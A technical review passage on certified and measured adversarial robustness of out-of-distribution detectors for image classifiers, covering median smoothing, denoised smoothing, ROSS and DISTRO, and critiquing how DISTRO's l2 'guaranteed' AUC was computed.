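Several popular detection scores have no upper limit b. The energy score, log Σₖ exp(fₖ), for instance, grows with the logits. The bound on the average of such a score over noisy copies is infinite, because an attacker might push a few copies to enormous scores.

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, replaced the average with the median. They were certifying object detectors, which draw labelled boxes around things in a picture, and needed bounds on the coordinates of the boxes. Their result applies to any real-valued function, including a detection score. The median score over the noisy copies of any z′ within distance r is at most the percentile

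Φ(r/σ)

of the scores over the noisy copies of z. This is the 69th percentile at r = σ/2, the 84th at r = σ and the 97.7th at r = 2σ.

The proof applies the tight bound to the function that is 1 when a copy scores above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. Let t be the 84th percentile of the scores of z's copies, and let r = σ. Then 16% of z's copies score above t, so the bound implies that the share of copies of z′ that score above t is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.16) + 1) = Φ(−1 + 1) = 0.5. At least half of the copies of z′ therefore score at most t, so their median score is also at most t.

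This bound is close to the median when the scores around z are close together, and a few extreme scores don't affect it. In Chiang and colleagues' example, where the scores around z follow a standard normal distribution, the median stays within ±r/σ, while the average has no useful bound.

The percentile also has to be estimated from samples. One upper bound is the largest of the n scores. It is too low only if all n scores fall below the true percentile, which for the 84th has probability 0.84ⁿ, or about 0.001 with 40 copies. This bound is crude, and with more copies a lower-ranked score is safe. Chiang and colleagues find the right rank from the binomial distribution. To certify a radius of 0.36 at σ = 0.25, which requires the 92.5th percentile, they used 2,000 copies per image and 99.999% confidence, so their bound is roughly the 1,900th score in ascending order.

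In object detection, smoothing lowered average precision, the standard accuracy measure, from 48.7% to 31.9%, and the certified average precision was only 4.2%. An attack on the smoothed detector lowered the share of objects it found by only 1.1%, so Chiang and colleagues concluded that the certificate was probably quite loose. For an outlier detector, the same percentile can serve as the certified bound u(z), which gives a guaranteed AUC if the in-distribution scores are also medians.

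### Certifying the decision to accept or reject

A detector that accepts an input when most of its noisy copies score above τ behaves like one that accepts when their median score is above τ, so certifying this vote is median smoothing at one fixed threshold. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) did this for Dirichlet-based models in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*. An ordinary classifier outputs one probability per class, while a Dirichlet-based model outputs a distribution over all such lists of probabilities. The detection score is the spread of this distribution, which is narrow when the evidence for one list is strong and wide when the input is unfamiliar.

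Kopetzki and colleagues tested four models with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and SVHN as the outliers. For each model, they chose the threshold that best separated in-distribution inputs from outliers on a validation set, smoothed the resulting yes-or-no decision, and computed its certified l2 radius. They counted an image as certified correct if the smoothed decision was right and had a positive radius, and as certified wrong if it was wrong and had a positive radius.

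The table gives their results at σ = 0.1, with shares in percent. The certified-wrong shares must refer to CIFAR-10 images, because they add up to nearly 100% with the certified-correct shares for CIFAR-10.

| Model | Trained on noisy images | CIFAR-10, certified correct | Mean radius | CIFAR-10, certified wrong | SVHN, certified correct | Mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriorNet | no | 83.2 | 0.26 | 15.9 | 3.7 | 0.10 |
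| PostNet | no | 23.6 | 0.17 | 74.9 | 99.3 | 0.23 |
| DDNet | no | 63.7 | 0.24 | 35.1 | 27.9 | 0.17 |
| EvNet | no | 53.2 | 0.15 | 43.0 | 54.9 | 0.11 |
| PriorNet | yes | 1.5 | 0.06 | 98.2 | 97.5 | 0.28 |
| PostNet | yes | 63.3 | 0.26 | 35.7 | 93.4 | 0.26 |
| DDNet | yes | 68.6 | 0.26 | 29.9 | 86.3 | 0.16 |
| EvNet | yes | 58.9 | 0.27 | 39.5 | 92.9 | 0.27 |

Without noise in training, PostNet provably rejects almost every house number, but it also provably rejects three quarters of the CIFAR-10 photographs. PriorNet accepts nearly everything. Kopetzki and colleagues conclude that each model is robust either on in-distribution data or on outliers, and that doing well on both is hard. The noise-trained PostNet, DDNet and EvNet models are partial exceptions because they certify most images of both kinds. Even so, the smoothed detectors provably reject between 30% and 40% of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

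A large mean radius can be a bad sign, because a detector that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of at most 3.8σ, which is 0.38 at σ = 0.1 and 0.76 at σ = 0.2. Kopetzki and colleagues report mean radii at these limits for a PriorNet trained on images with label-changing attacks. At σ = 0.1, it provably accepts 99.8% of CIFAR-10 images with a mean radius of 0.38 and provably rejects no SVHN image. At σ = 0.2, it provably rejects every SVHN image with a mean radius of 0.76 and provably accepts no CIFAR-10 image. Votes this close to unanimous suggest that the detector hardly responds to its input.

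The threshold is probably part of the trouble. Noise can shift the scores of all images in the same direction, so nearly all of them may fall on one side of a threshold that worked at another noise level. A guaranteed AUC based on percentiles would not depend on a threshold, but Kopetzki and colleagues certify only decisions at a single threshold.

### An "uncertain" class

In *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024) let the classifier vote "uncertain" on a noisy copy whenever an uncertainty measure, such as the entropy of its class probabilities, is above a threshold. They chose the threshold so that accuracy on validation images dropped by at most one percentage point. If the smoothed classifier predicts a class rather than "uncertain", they compute two radii: one within which the prediction provably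 stays the same and confident, and another within which it may change to "uncertain" but provably not to a different class.

Suppose 70% of the noisy copies of a dog photograph vote "dog", 20% "uncertain" and 10% "cat", with σ = 0.25. The radius for a confident "dog" compares 70% with 20%:

(σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(0.7) − Φ⁻¹(0.2) ) ≈ 0.17.

For the other radius, the "uncertain" votes count on the dog's side, so the split is 90% to 10% and the radius is about 0.32.

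In the most favourable CIFAR-10 experiment, the certified radius that allows "uncertain" was on average 20.93% larger than the ordinary certified radius, while the radius for a confident prediction was 11.75% smaller. Däubener and colleagues point out that a classifier that always votes "uncertain" would have the largest possible radius against wrong labels but no accuracy. Kopetzki and colleagues' results have the same problem.

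These radii apply to correctly labelled in-distribution images. In a test on clean images, Däubener and colleagues found that the smoothed classifier labelled 200 outliers, pictures of telephones and keyboards from CIFAR-100, "uncertain" more often than it did CIFAR-10 images. Cohen and colleagues' theorem would also give a radius within which such an outlier provably stays "uncertain", but the comparison doesn't include these radii.

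### ROSS: median smoothing without a certificate

ROSS, the defence that Stoica and colleagues proposed in May 2026, applies median smoothing to existing detection scores. It uses 25 noisy copies per image at σ = 0.1. It also measures how unstable the score is, using the median absolute deviation m, which is the median distance of the 25 scores from their own median S. Let T be the value that 95% of held-out in-distribution images exceed with their median scores. If S is at most T, the ROSS score is simply S. Above T, stable inputs get a bonus:

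ROSS = T + (S − T) · (1 + 0.05/m).

ROSS gets its strongest results with fDBD, a base score that estimates how far an input lies from the classifier's decision boundaries. Under attacks that raise outliers' scores, ROSS with fDBD has an average AUC on CIFAR-10 of 81.0% at 2/255, 74.6% at 4/255 and 58.8% at 8/255, compared with 69.5%, 43.5% and 17.9% for plain fDBD. On CIFAR-100, the AUC of ROSS with fDBD drops from 65.4% at 2/255 to 44.7% at 8/255, which is worse than random guessing.

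Choosing the noise level involves the same tradeoff as in certified smoothing. The next table shows the AUC on CIFAR-10 with GEN, a base score built on the entropy of the class probabilities.

| σ | Clean | Attacked, 2/255 | Attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2 | 77.7 | 18.9 |
| 0.05 | 89.6 | 79.3 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 84.7 | 78.8 | 54.3 |
| 0.25 | 58.8 | 57.7 | 50.5 |

These attacks raise the image's base score and ignore the noise and the median. An attacker who knows about ROSS would target the ROSS score directly. Stoica and colleagues tried this in an appendix, with an attack that averages gradients over random noise, at 4/255 and with five noisy copies. ROSS's AUC was about 3 points higher under this attack than under the standard one. They argue that averaged gradients are too imprecise to help at such low noise levels, and cite earlier work that found an advantage only from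 about σ = 0.5. Attacks without access to gradients also failed to lower the results reliably at radii up to 8/255.

Five noisy copies may be too few for the adaptive test of ROSS. Salman and colleagues attacked smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers with noise levels from 0.12 to 1.0. With one noisy copy per step, their attack on the smoothed model was weaker than an ordinary attack on the base model. Adding copies made it stronger, with noticeable gains up to about 128. The ROSS test therefore doesn't rule out a stronger attack, and 81.0% and 58.8% remain upper limits on the worst-case AUC.

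Median smoothing could in principle give a lower limit, but not with these settings. Covering every change of up to 2/255 per pixel on a CIFAR image takes an l2 radius of (2/255) × √3072 ≈ 0.435, and the radius grows with the number of pixels. At σ = 0.1 this is 4.35 standard deviations, so the bound on the median is the 99.9993rd percentile of the scores of noisy copies of the outlier. The largest of 25 scores has about a 0.02% chance of reaching that percentile. Making the largest score a valid bound with 99.9% confidence would take about a million noisy copies per outlier.

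With σ = 0.25, the 95.9th percentile and about 165 copies would be enough, but ROSS's clean AUC with GEN would then be only 58.8% (see table). Measured robustness, by contrast, hardly depends on the number of copies. When Stoica and colleagues tested ROSS with GEN at 8/255, the AUC was 54.8% with either five or 100 copies.

The stability bonus would not prevent certification. The ROSS score is above T exactly when the median S is above T, so proving that the median stays below T throughout the ball would also prove that ROSS rejects the outlier at that threshold.

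## Do the published smoothing results hold for a fixed ball?

DISTRO, the detector that Franco and colleagues built by adding a denoiser to ProoD, has a published "guaranteed" l2 AUC of 88.97% on CIFAR-10. ProoD gets 52.36% on the same measure, and its l∞ guarantee on the same outliers averages 59.56%. DISTRO's figure is not a lower bound on the worst-case AUC at any fixed radius, because of how Franco and colleagues turned a correct theorem into an AUC.

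### Removing the noise before classifying

Denoised smoothing puts a denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier to help it classify noisy copies of the input. The two networks together are one function of the noisy copy, so the tight smoothing bound applies to the pair, however poorly the denoiser works.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images and learn to do so by reversing a gradual addition of noise. At step t of that process, a training image x has become

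xₜ = √αₜ · x + √(1 − αₜ) · (standard normal noise),

where αₜ shrinks as t grows. Smoothing leaves the image at full strength and adds noise with standard deviation σ. Multiplying such a copy by √αₜ gives exactly the form above, provided that

σ² = (1 − αₜ)/αₜ.

For example, αₜ is 0.8 when σ = 0.5. For each noisy copy, the program looks up the step t that fits σ, scales the copy, runs the diffusion model once and classifies the result.

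Generating a picture normally takes many calls, each of which removes some noise and adds a little fresh noise. Carlini and colleagues found that this full process gives sharper pictures than a single call but worse classification, because the model adds details that were not in the original. A single call gives a blurry but mostly faithful picture. Many calls can help if they add no fresh noise. A sampler of that kind raised the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier at σ = 0.5 from 64.0% to 73.0%, using 35 calls per noisy copy.

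Carlini and colleagues reported certified accuracy at fixed l2 radii, counting an image only if the classifier was right and provably stayed right for every perturbation within the radius. On ImageNet, certified accuracy was 71.1% at radius 0.5, 14 points above the best earlier method. At radius 3 it was 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method. Each noise level also has a maximum radius that can be certified. At σ = 0.25, certified accuracy fell from 71.1% at radius 0.5 to 0.0% at radius 1.

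A later evaluation, *Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2025), put a one-step diffusion denoiser in front of DINOv2, a general-purpose image model. Strong noise cut performance on clean images by 14% to 33% in classification, segmentation and image retrieval, and by up to 57% in depth estimation. Weak noise barely reduced clean performance but protected poorly. Under attacks that ignored the denoiser and changed each pixel by at most 3/255, classification accuracy with weak noise was 46.3% for a standard gradient attack and 2.2% for one that also shifts, flips and rescales the image at random while searching.

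### What the denoiser adds to ProoD

DISTRO keeps ProoD's discriminator d and its formula for mixing the classifier's output with a uniform guess. The only change is that the classifier sees a noisy, denoised copy of the input:

p(y | x) = p(y | denoise(x + δ), in) · d(x) + (1 − d(x))/K,  δ ~ N(0, σ²I).

The classifier can be any standard detector. Franco and colleagues used ProoD's classifier, so any difference between DISTRO and ProoD comes from the denoiser. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results in percent. The AUCs are averages over eight outlier sets of 1,000 images each.

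| Measure | ProoD | DISTRO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.46 | 95.47 |
| Clean AUC | 98.72 | 98.72 |
| GAUC, l∞ radius 0.01 | 59.56 | 59.53 |
| AAUC, l∞ radius 0.01 | 64.22 | 83.24 |
| "Guaranteed" l2 AUC | 52.36 | 88.97 |

The l∞ guarantee comes from the discriminator alone, as in ProoD, so nothing placed in front of the classifier can change an outlier's bound. The denoiser affects the l∞ GAUC only by very slightly lowering the scores of real photographs. Franco and colleagues think fine-tuning the classifier together with the denoiser would remove this drop.

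The denoiser raises the AUC under attack, perhaps because it removes much of the attacker's perturbation, or perhaps because it makes the attack itself work badly. Franco and colleagues raise the second possibility when they discuss accuracy on attacked photographs. They write that the denoiser's randomness adds variance to the gradients an attacker follows, so "standard attacks become much less effective". In those accuracy tests, they also ran a version of the attack meant for randomized models and reported the lower of the two accuracies. This makes their accuracy of 73.34% at radius 2/255, compared with 2.69% for ProoD, fairly good evidence that the denoiser really helps.

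Franco and colleagues attacked outliers with the settings that Meinke and colleagues had used on ProoD, which involves no randomness. These attacks are long, with up to 500 gradient steps from several starting points and 5,000 queries of a gradient-free attack, but an attack designed for a fixed function can still fail on a score that changes at every call. Belousov and colleagues saw a gradient attack fail in this way. When they ran every attack step through a denoiser with strong noise, the resulting images barely harmed the model, even when it was defended with weak noise that other attacks defeat.

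The worst-case AUC of DISTRO at l∞ radius 0.01 therefore lies between 59.53% and 83.24%, a range of almost 24 points. ProoD's range is less than five points wide. The advantage under attack also depends on the models. When Franco and colleagues retrained all methods with a ResNet-18 and the same 50,000 training outliers, DISTRO's AAUC was 71.70% and ProoD's was 64.61%. DISTRO's l∞ GAUC was lower than ProoD's, at 59.86% compared with 63.44%.

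No single version of DISTRO is shown to have all the results in its column. Franco and colleagues used σ = 0.12 for the l2 figure and σ = √d · ε for l∞, where d is the number of pixel values, which gives about 0.55 at ε = 0.01. Neither noise level fits an accuracy of 95.47%. The smoothed model provably gives the right label, at some radius above zero, for only 82.77% of CIFAR-10 photographs at σ = 0.12 and 65.63% at σ = 0.25. With 10,000 noisy copies, a label needs only slightly more than half of the votes to be certified, so the smoothed model's accuracy is probably not much higher than these figures. The 95.47% probably comes from a run with little or no noise.

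### From a correct bound to an AUC

The l2 theorem starts from the simple smoothing bound, which lets a smoothed score rise by at most √(2/π) · r/σ over a distance r. Let p be the smoothed probability of an input's most likely class. For r, Franco and colleagues insert the certified label radius σΦ⁻¹(p), which requires p above 1/2, so σ cancels and the smoothed confidence H satisfies

H(z′) ≤ p + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p)  whenever ‖z′ − z‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

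This bound is true, but the radius of the ball it covers depends on the input. At σ = 0.12, the radius is 0.015 for p = 0.55 and 0.197 for p = 0.95. A guaranteed AUC needs the same radius around every outlier, because the attacker can perturb an input just as much when the detector's confidence is low.

The bound is also often vacuous, because it exceeds 1, the largest possible probability, when p is above about 0.66. For p = 0.95, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.645, and the bound is 0.95 + 0.798 × 1.645 ≈ 2.26.

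To compute the l2 AUC, Franco and colleagues drew 10,000 noisy copies of each test image, estimated p and used the right-hand side of the bound as the image's score. They gave a score of 0 to every image with p of at most 1/2 because, they said, the slope limit does not hold for such images and their scores can't be bounded. But the slope limit holds for every p, and their proof of it never uses p. Only the label radius requires p to be above 1/2.

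A score of 0 is the best result an outlier can have, and it is even below 1/K, the lowest confidence the model can output. In a guaranteed AUC, an outlier without a proof should get the vacuous bound of 1, which counts against the detector, but here a missing proof counts in the detector's favour.

Franco and colleagues also applied the upper-bound formula to real photographs, although a GAUC uses upper bounds only for outliers. An upper bound on a photograph's score can only improve the detector's result. To also cover attacks on photographs, they would need a lower bound on those scores.

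Together, these choices remove the attacker from the calculation. Write s(p) for the score, which is 0 up to p = 1/2 and p + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p) above it. This function never decreases, and it increases strictly above 1/2. For a photograph with smoothed probability pₓ and an outlier with smoothed probability p_z,

s(pₓ) > s(p_z)  exactly when  pₓ > p_z and pₓ > 1/2.

The bound therefore ranks images in the same order as p, except that all images with p of at most 1/2 are tied. The 88.97% figure is essentially the AUC of the smoothed model on clean outliers. The horizontal axis in Franco and colleagues' plot of these scores is marked only up to 1.25, so their code may scale the second term differently from the printed formula. That would not matter, because any increasing function of p gives the same ranking.

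This also explains why ProoD does so badly on the l2 measure. Its classifier never learned to handle noisy pictures, and at σ = 0.12 it provably gives the right label for only 33.92% of CIFAR-10 photographs. Its AUC of 52.36% is close to guessing, and its l2 FPR95 is 100.0% on all eight outlier sets. The formula gives exactly 100.0% when more than 5% of the photographs score 0, because the threshold that accepts 95% of them is then 0 and lets every outlier through. The gap between ProoD and DISTRO measures how much better the denoiser copes with random noise, and is little evidence of how the detectors handle deliberate changes to outliers.

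The probability p may be the share of noisy copies that the classifier assigns to the top class, rather than a confidence, because Franco and colleagues estimated it with a binomial test, which is designed for counts. In that case, an outlier can have p close to 1 even if the classifier gives the top class only 12% on every copy. The discriminator would then have no effect on the l2 figure, because it never changes which class is most likely.

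### The same images in a fixed ball

The tight smoothing bound Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ) is valid for every outlier at a fixed radius r. The table compares it with the published formula at σ = 0.12 and r = 0.06.

| Smoothed probability p | Score in the published protocol | Radius it refers to | Valid bound at radius 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | none | 0.22 |
| 0.40 | 0 | none | 0.60 |
| 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.015 | 0.73 |
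| 0.70 | 1.12 | 0.063 | 0.85 |
| 0.80 | 1.47 | 0.101 | 0.91 |
| 0.95 | 2.26 | 0.197 | 0.98 |

For example, an outlier might have p = 0.40 and a photograph p = 0.55. The published protocol scores them 0 and 0.65 and counts the pair as provably in the right order. But an attacker with a budget of 0.06 might raise the outlier to 0.60, above the photograph's 0.55, so a correct calculation doesn't count the pair. Allowing for sampling error with 10,000 copies raises the outlier's bound to 0.62. The same happens with an outlier at 0.70 and a photograph at 0.80, because the outlier's valid bound is 0.85.

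In general, a pair is provably in the right order at radius r when

Φ⁻¹(pₓ) − Φ⁻¹(p_z) > r/σ.

The published protocol in effect requires only that the difference be positive, which is this condition at r = 0. As r grows, fewer pairs satisfy the condition, so a true l2 GAUC starts near the published figure and falls. How fast it falls depends on how far apart the two groups of scores are, which an average AUC does not measure. The correct calculation needs no new runs of the network, since the 10,000 noisy copies per image already give every p.

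A useful certificate for the l∞ ball of radius 0.01 that GOOD and ProoD use also needs much more noise than σ = 0.12. On CIFAR images, covering that ball takes an l2 radius of about 0.55, or 4.6 standard deviations at that noise level. An outlier with a smoothed confidence of only 0.15 would then have an upper bound on its confidence above 0.998, and almost no photograph could provably outrank it.

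Franco and colleagues state some of these limits. They write that the l2 and l∞ guarantees are not directly comparable, because they bounded only outliers for l∞ but both kinds of image for l2, and because they accepted any positive radius for l2 but fixed it at 0.01 for l∞. They also note that the bound applies only to the smoothed classifier and holds with high probability, not certainty. In a footnote, they suggest dealing with the difference in radius by requiring each certified radius to be at least √d · ε. At σ = 0.12 and ε = 0.01, no image could meet this requirement, because even a unanimous vote over 10,000 copies certifies a radius of at most about 0.38, and the requirement is 0.55. Under the same scoring rule, every outlier that failed the test would again get a 0.

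These caveats concern comparisons between l2 and l∞, but the l2 figure is also not a guarantee on its own. The version Franco and colleagues published in the proceedings of an IJCAI workshop in August 2023 has the same theorem and figures as their preprint.

### A guarantee that beats the attack

One l∞ result contradicts the definitions of the metrics. In the comparison that uses a ResNet-18 for every method, ATOM, a detector that trains on attacked outliers and has an extra output neuron for them, has a GAUC of 97.63% and an AAUC of 62.79%, both at radius 0.01. The GAUC can't be higher than the AAUC, because the worst-case AUC lies between them. The false positive rates are also inconsistent, since ATOM's guaranteed FPR95 is 0.00% while the measured rate is 8.7% on clean outliers and 51.56% under attack.

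The error is probably in the guaranteed figures. An attack produces an actual image, whose score can be checked by running the network on it, whereas a bound depends on the code handling every layer and output correctly. ATOM's extra neuron may have caused the error. The original ATOM model, which uses a different architecture, has an l∞ GAUC of 0.00% in the main comparison.

That original model also has the highest l2 figure on CIFAR-10, at 97.15%, compared with DISTRO's 88.97%. Yet attacks within the l∞ ball of radius 0.01 reduce its AUC to 44.65%, and its certified accuracy on noisy photographs is 0.00%. According to Franco and colleagues, any slight perturbation of a photograph activates its outlier neuron. The l∞ attack is larger than the balls used for the l2 figure, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, it is odd that a detector that rejects slightly noisy photographs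 scores highest on a measure of certified detection under noise.

### The effect on the overall comparison

The main claim for DISTRO, an improvement of about 13% on CIFAR-10 over earlier approaches, also depends partly on the l2 figures. Franco and colleagues averaged accuracy and twelve detection measures. Subtracting each false positive rate from 100 before averaging reproduces their averages exactly. Three of the thirteen numbers are l2 "guarantees" (the AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve and the FPR95). The next table shows the published averages with and without those three.

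| Detector | Average of all 13 | Average without the l2 measures |
|---|---|---|
| DISTRO | 77.08 | 78.82 |
| GOOD₈₀ | 64.74 | 75.28 |
| ProoD | 64.09 | 71.43 |
| ACET | 59.64 | 63.46 |
| ATOM | 64.79 | 55.46 |

DISTRO still leads, but its margin over the next-best detector shrinks from 12.3 points to 3.5. The runner-up is now GOOD₈₀, which is about five points less accurate as a classifier. Most of DISTRO's remaining lead over ProoD comes from the measurements under attack, where the denoiser's randomness makes the results hardest to trust.

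## How far apart are certified and measured robustness, and why?

Perturbing the outliers lowers a detector's AUC from its clean value towards its worst-case value, and this drop reflects a real vulnerability in the detector. The worst-case value lies between the guaranteed AUC (GAUC), which is a lower bound, and the adversarial AUC (AAUC), which is an upper bound. The gap between these bounds reflects uncertainty about the worst case, which can come from a weak attack, a loose guarantee or both.

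The table separates the shown loss (clean AUC minus AAUC) from the unknown part (AAUC minus GAUC) for detectors built on CIFAR-10 classifiers, with SVHN house numbers as outliers and an l∞ radius of 0.01. The figures come from Meinke and colleagues, who attacked all of these detectors and retrained the ACET and GOOD models themselves.

| Detector | Clean AUC | AAUC | GAUC | Shown loss | Unknown part |
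|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 97.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.3 | 0.0 |
| ACET | 99.3 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 94.7 | 4.6 |
| GOOD₁₀₀ | 62.6 | 36.3 | 34.9 | 26.3 | 1.4 |
| ProoD | 98.3 | 54.1 | 53.3 | 44.2 | 0.8 |
| GOOD₈₀ | 90.8 | 76.8 | 43.4 | 14.0 | 33.4 |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 90.0 | 84.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 84.0 |

A small gap between certified and measured robustness does not mean that a detector is good. Outlier Exposure has no gap because the attack left it with no measured robustness. The adversarially trained classifier, a published network trained to keep its labels under attack, lost only six points, but no proof rules out a stronger attack that would remove the other 84.

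### How the attacks work

Most of these attacks use projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step computes how the detection score changes with every pixel and moves the pixels in the direction that raises the score. It then returns any pixel outside the ball or the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest allowed value. Bitterwolf and colleagues ran Auto-PGD, a version that sets its step sizes automatically, with 500 steps and five random restarts on 1,000 outliers per test set. They kept the highest confidence that any attack reached on each outlier.

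They also ran a transfer attack, starting another round of PGD on each detector from the best perturbed images found against all the other detectors. This can work against a detector whose own gradient isn't useful to an attacker.

Meinke and colleagues used the same Auto-PGD settings, except on Restricted ImageNet, where a memory leak prevented them from running Auto-PGD. They added a 200-step PGD attack that halves its step size when a step fails to raise the confidence and increases it by 10% otherwise. This attack started from seven points per outlier: one with every pixel moved towards mid-grey as far as the ball allows, three random points in the ball, and three copies of the outlier with tiny amounts of noise. They also ran Square Attack, which uses no gradients but tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that raise the score, for up to 5,000 evaluations of the network.

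This takes up to 3,900 gradient steps and 5,000 further evaluations per outlier, whereas an IBP bound takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

### Why gradients vanish on outliers

A classifier that labels photographs well can't be completely flat around them, because its output has to respond to what they show, but training aims to make its confidence flat around outliers. Where a whole layer is switched off, the confidence is constant, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to move in. The attack then returns the original outlier, and the AAUC is as high as the clean AUC even if a harmful point exists elsewhere in the ball.

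Suppose the confidence rises only through one neuron, ReLU(m − 0.65), where m is the average brightness of 100 pixels. Every pixel in the outlier is 0.5, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.3. The neuron is off at the outlier, so the gradient there is zero. Brightening every pixel to 0.8 raises m to 0.8 and turns the neuron on. A random starting point almost never does, because each pixel is uniform between 0.2 and 0.8, which gives m a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.017. The threshold of 0.65 is almost nine standard deviations above that mean. With one pixel instead of 100, a quarter of random starts would work. Random restarts therefore become less effective as the number of pixels grows, while a deliberately chosen start can succeed immediately.

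On MNIST, where the radius is 0.3, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that random perturbations of that size landed in regions where GOOD's output was flat, so they started Auto-PGD within 0.01 of the original image. They also built a high-contrast start, which turns pixels above 0.7 fully white and darkens all others by up to 0.3, and was more likely to have a usable gradient.

The transfer attack mattered most for CEDA, which minimises the logarithm of the confidence on training outliers. Without transferred starting points, CEDA looked much more robust than it was. Even with them, its AAUC on CIFAR-100 was 31.9%, compared with 11.0% for Outlier Exposure, although the two have almost the same training objective. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that some of their AAUCs may still be too high.

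### ACET and ATOM

ACET and ATOM both train on attacked outliers and have no certificates, so the evidence for their robustness comes from attacks. Their measured robustness varies widely between models. The table gives AAUCs at radius 0.01 for CIFAR-10 classifiers. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained and attacked the model in the first row, and Meinke and colleagues attacked the others.

| Model | Accuracy | AAUC, CIFAR-100 | AAUC, SVHN |
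|---|---|---|---|
| ACET, trained by Bitterwolf and colleagues | 89.3 | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| ACET, published by ATOM's developers | 91.5 | 80.5 | 87.6 |
| ACET, retrained by Meinke and colleagues | 93.4 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| ATOM, published by its developers | 95.2 | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| ATOM, retrained by Meinke and colleagues | 93.6 | 21.7 | 24.1 |

ATOM is the clearer case of a detector that looked robust because the attack used to test it was weak. Its originally reported AAUCs were almost perfect at a radius of 8/255, but a stronger attack reduced its AAUC to 14.4% at 0.01, about a third of that radius. Because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one, the worst-case AUC at 8/255 can't exceed 14.4% either, so the earlier claim is wrong at both radii. For CIFAR-100 classifiers with CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the published ATOM and ACET models both had an AAUC of 0.2%.

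ACET's results have a different cause, since the published CIFAR-10 model withstood Meinke and colleagues' attacks but their retrained model did not. They observed that training with either ACET or ATOM sometimes produces almost no robustness. The retrained models' robustness also varies widely across datasets. The ACET model has an AAUC of 99.9% on uniform noise but 5.6% on held-out images from OpenImages, the dataset that supplied its training outliers. One retrained ATOM model for CIFAR-100 reached AAUCs between 50.3% and 80.7%, but its accuracy was 68.3%, compared with 77.4% for a plain classifier.

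Meinke and colleagues write that ProoD's guarantees exceed the measured robustness of ATOM and ACET on three of four outlier sets. They say their retraining of those models isn't responsible, because the published models do even worse. Their own results contradict this for ACET on CIFAR-10, where the published model's AAUCs range from 80.5% to 98.3% on the four sets, far above ProoD's guarantees. An operator still can't tell how much a stronger attack would lower those AAUCs.

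### Weak attacks and loose bounds

Measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack, as the results for GOOD₈₀ show. With CIFAR-100 as the outliers, Bitterwolf and colleagues measured an AAUC of 48.2% for their published model, while Meinke and colleagues attacked the same network and got 63.9%. On smooth noise, the two figures were 74.1% and 88.5%. The GAUC differed little between the two papers, at 42.3% and 42.5% on CIFAR-100 and 59.4% and 57.3% on smooth noise. Using a different set of 1,000 outliers could shift an AUC by a point or two, but not by the roughly 15 points separating the AAUC results.

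The most likely reason is the transfer attack, which Meinke and colleagues don't list among their attacks. They suggest that GOOD is hard to attack because the attacker has to raise confidence in "an essentially random class". That makes the worst case harder to find but doesn't make it any better. On CIFAR-100, the gap between certified and measured robustness for this network is 5.9 points with the stronger attack and 21.4 with the weaker one. The 76.8% in the SVHN table is for a retrained GOOD₈₀ under the weaker attack, so it is probably too high as well.

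Loose bounds have a visible effect too. The next table follows the GOOD models from Bitterwolf and colleagues' paper on CIFAR-100 outliers.

| Model | AAUC | GAUC | Unknown part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD₂₀ | 32.4 | 11.8 | 20.6 |
| GOOD₄₀ | 38.2 | 24.8 | 13.4 |
| GOOD₆₀ | 42.6 | 34.9 | 7.7 |
| GOOD₈₀ | 48.2 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| GOOD₉₀ | 51.5 | 49.6 | 1.9 |
| GOOD₁₀₀ | 54.7 | 54.2 | 0.5 |

From GOOD₂₀ to GOOD₁₀₀, the worst-case loss covers more of the training outliers, and the bounds tighten until the GAUC and AAUC are almost equal. The attack was the same for every model, so the 20-point gap at GOOD₂₀ comes at least partly from bounds that training didn't tighten. The gap can stay large even with full coverage. On handwritten letters, the MNIST model GOOD₁₀₀ has an AAUC of 53.8% and a GAUC of 3.3%, and the true worst-case AUC could be anywhere between them.

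For ProoD, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the AAUC and the GAUC differ by 0.6 to 1.4 points on the four main outlier sets. Meinke and colleagues take this as evidence that their IBP bounds are tight and their attack is strong. Both are true there, but the gap is also small because the classifier is fragile. ProoD's certificate assumes that an attacker can make the classifier completely certain of a wrong label. On ordinary images this assumption barely loosens the certificate, because an attacker can in fact do so. Outlier Exposure, which uses the same kind of classifier without a discriminator, has AAUCs of at most 2.7% on these sets.

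The gap between certified and measured robustness is wide when the classifier resists attacks. On uniform noise, ProoD has an AAUC of 94.7% and a GAUC of 35.0%. The discriminator alone has 46.7% on both measures, so its bound doesn't cause the gap. Either the classifier really does stay unsure around noise images, or the attacks failed to make it confident. Meinke and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. The gap is also wide when the discriminator is combined with the adversarially trained classifier, which resists attacks on photographs too.

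### Choosing between two detectors

Detector A is provably more robust than detector B if A's GAUC is higher than B's AAUC. Comparing two GAUCs or two AAUCs isn't enough, because a better bound may raise a GAUC and a better attack may lower an AAUC. The table applies this test to Meinke and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, giving each detector's range from GAUC to AAUC.

| Outliers | GOOD₈₀ | ProoD | Provably more robust |
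|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 47.1 to 57.1 | 46.1 to 46.8 | GOOD₈₀, by 0.3 points |
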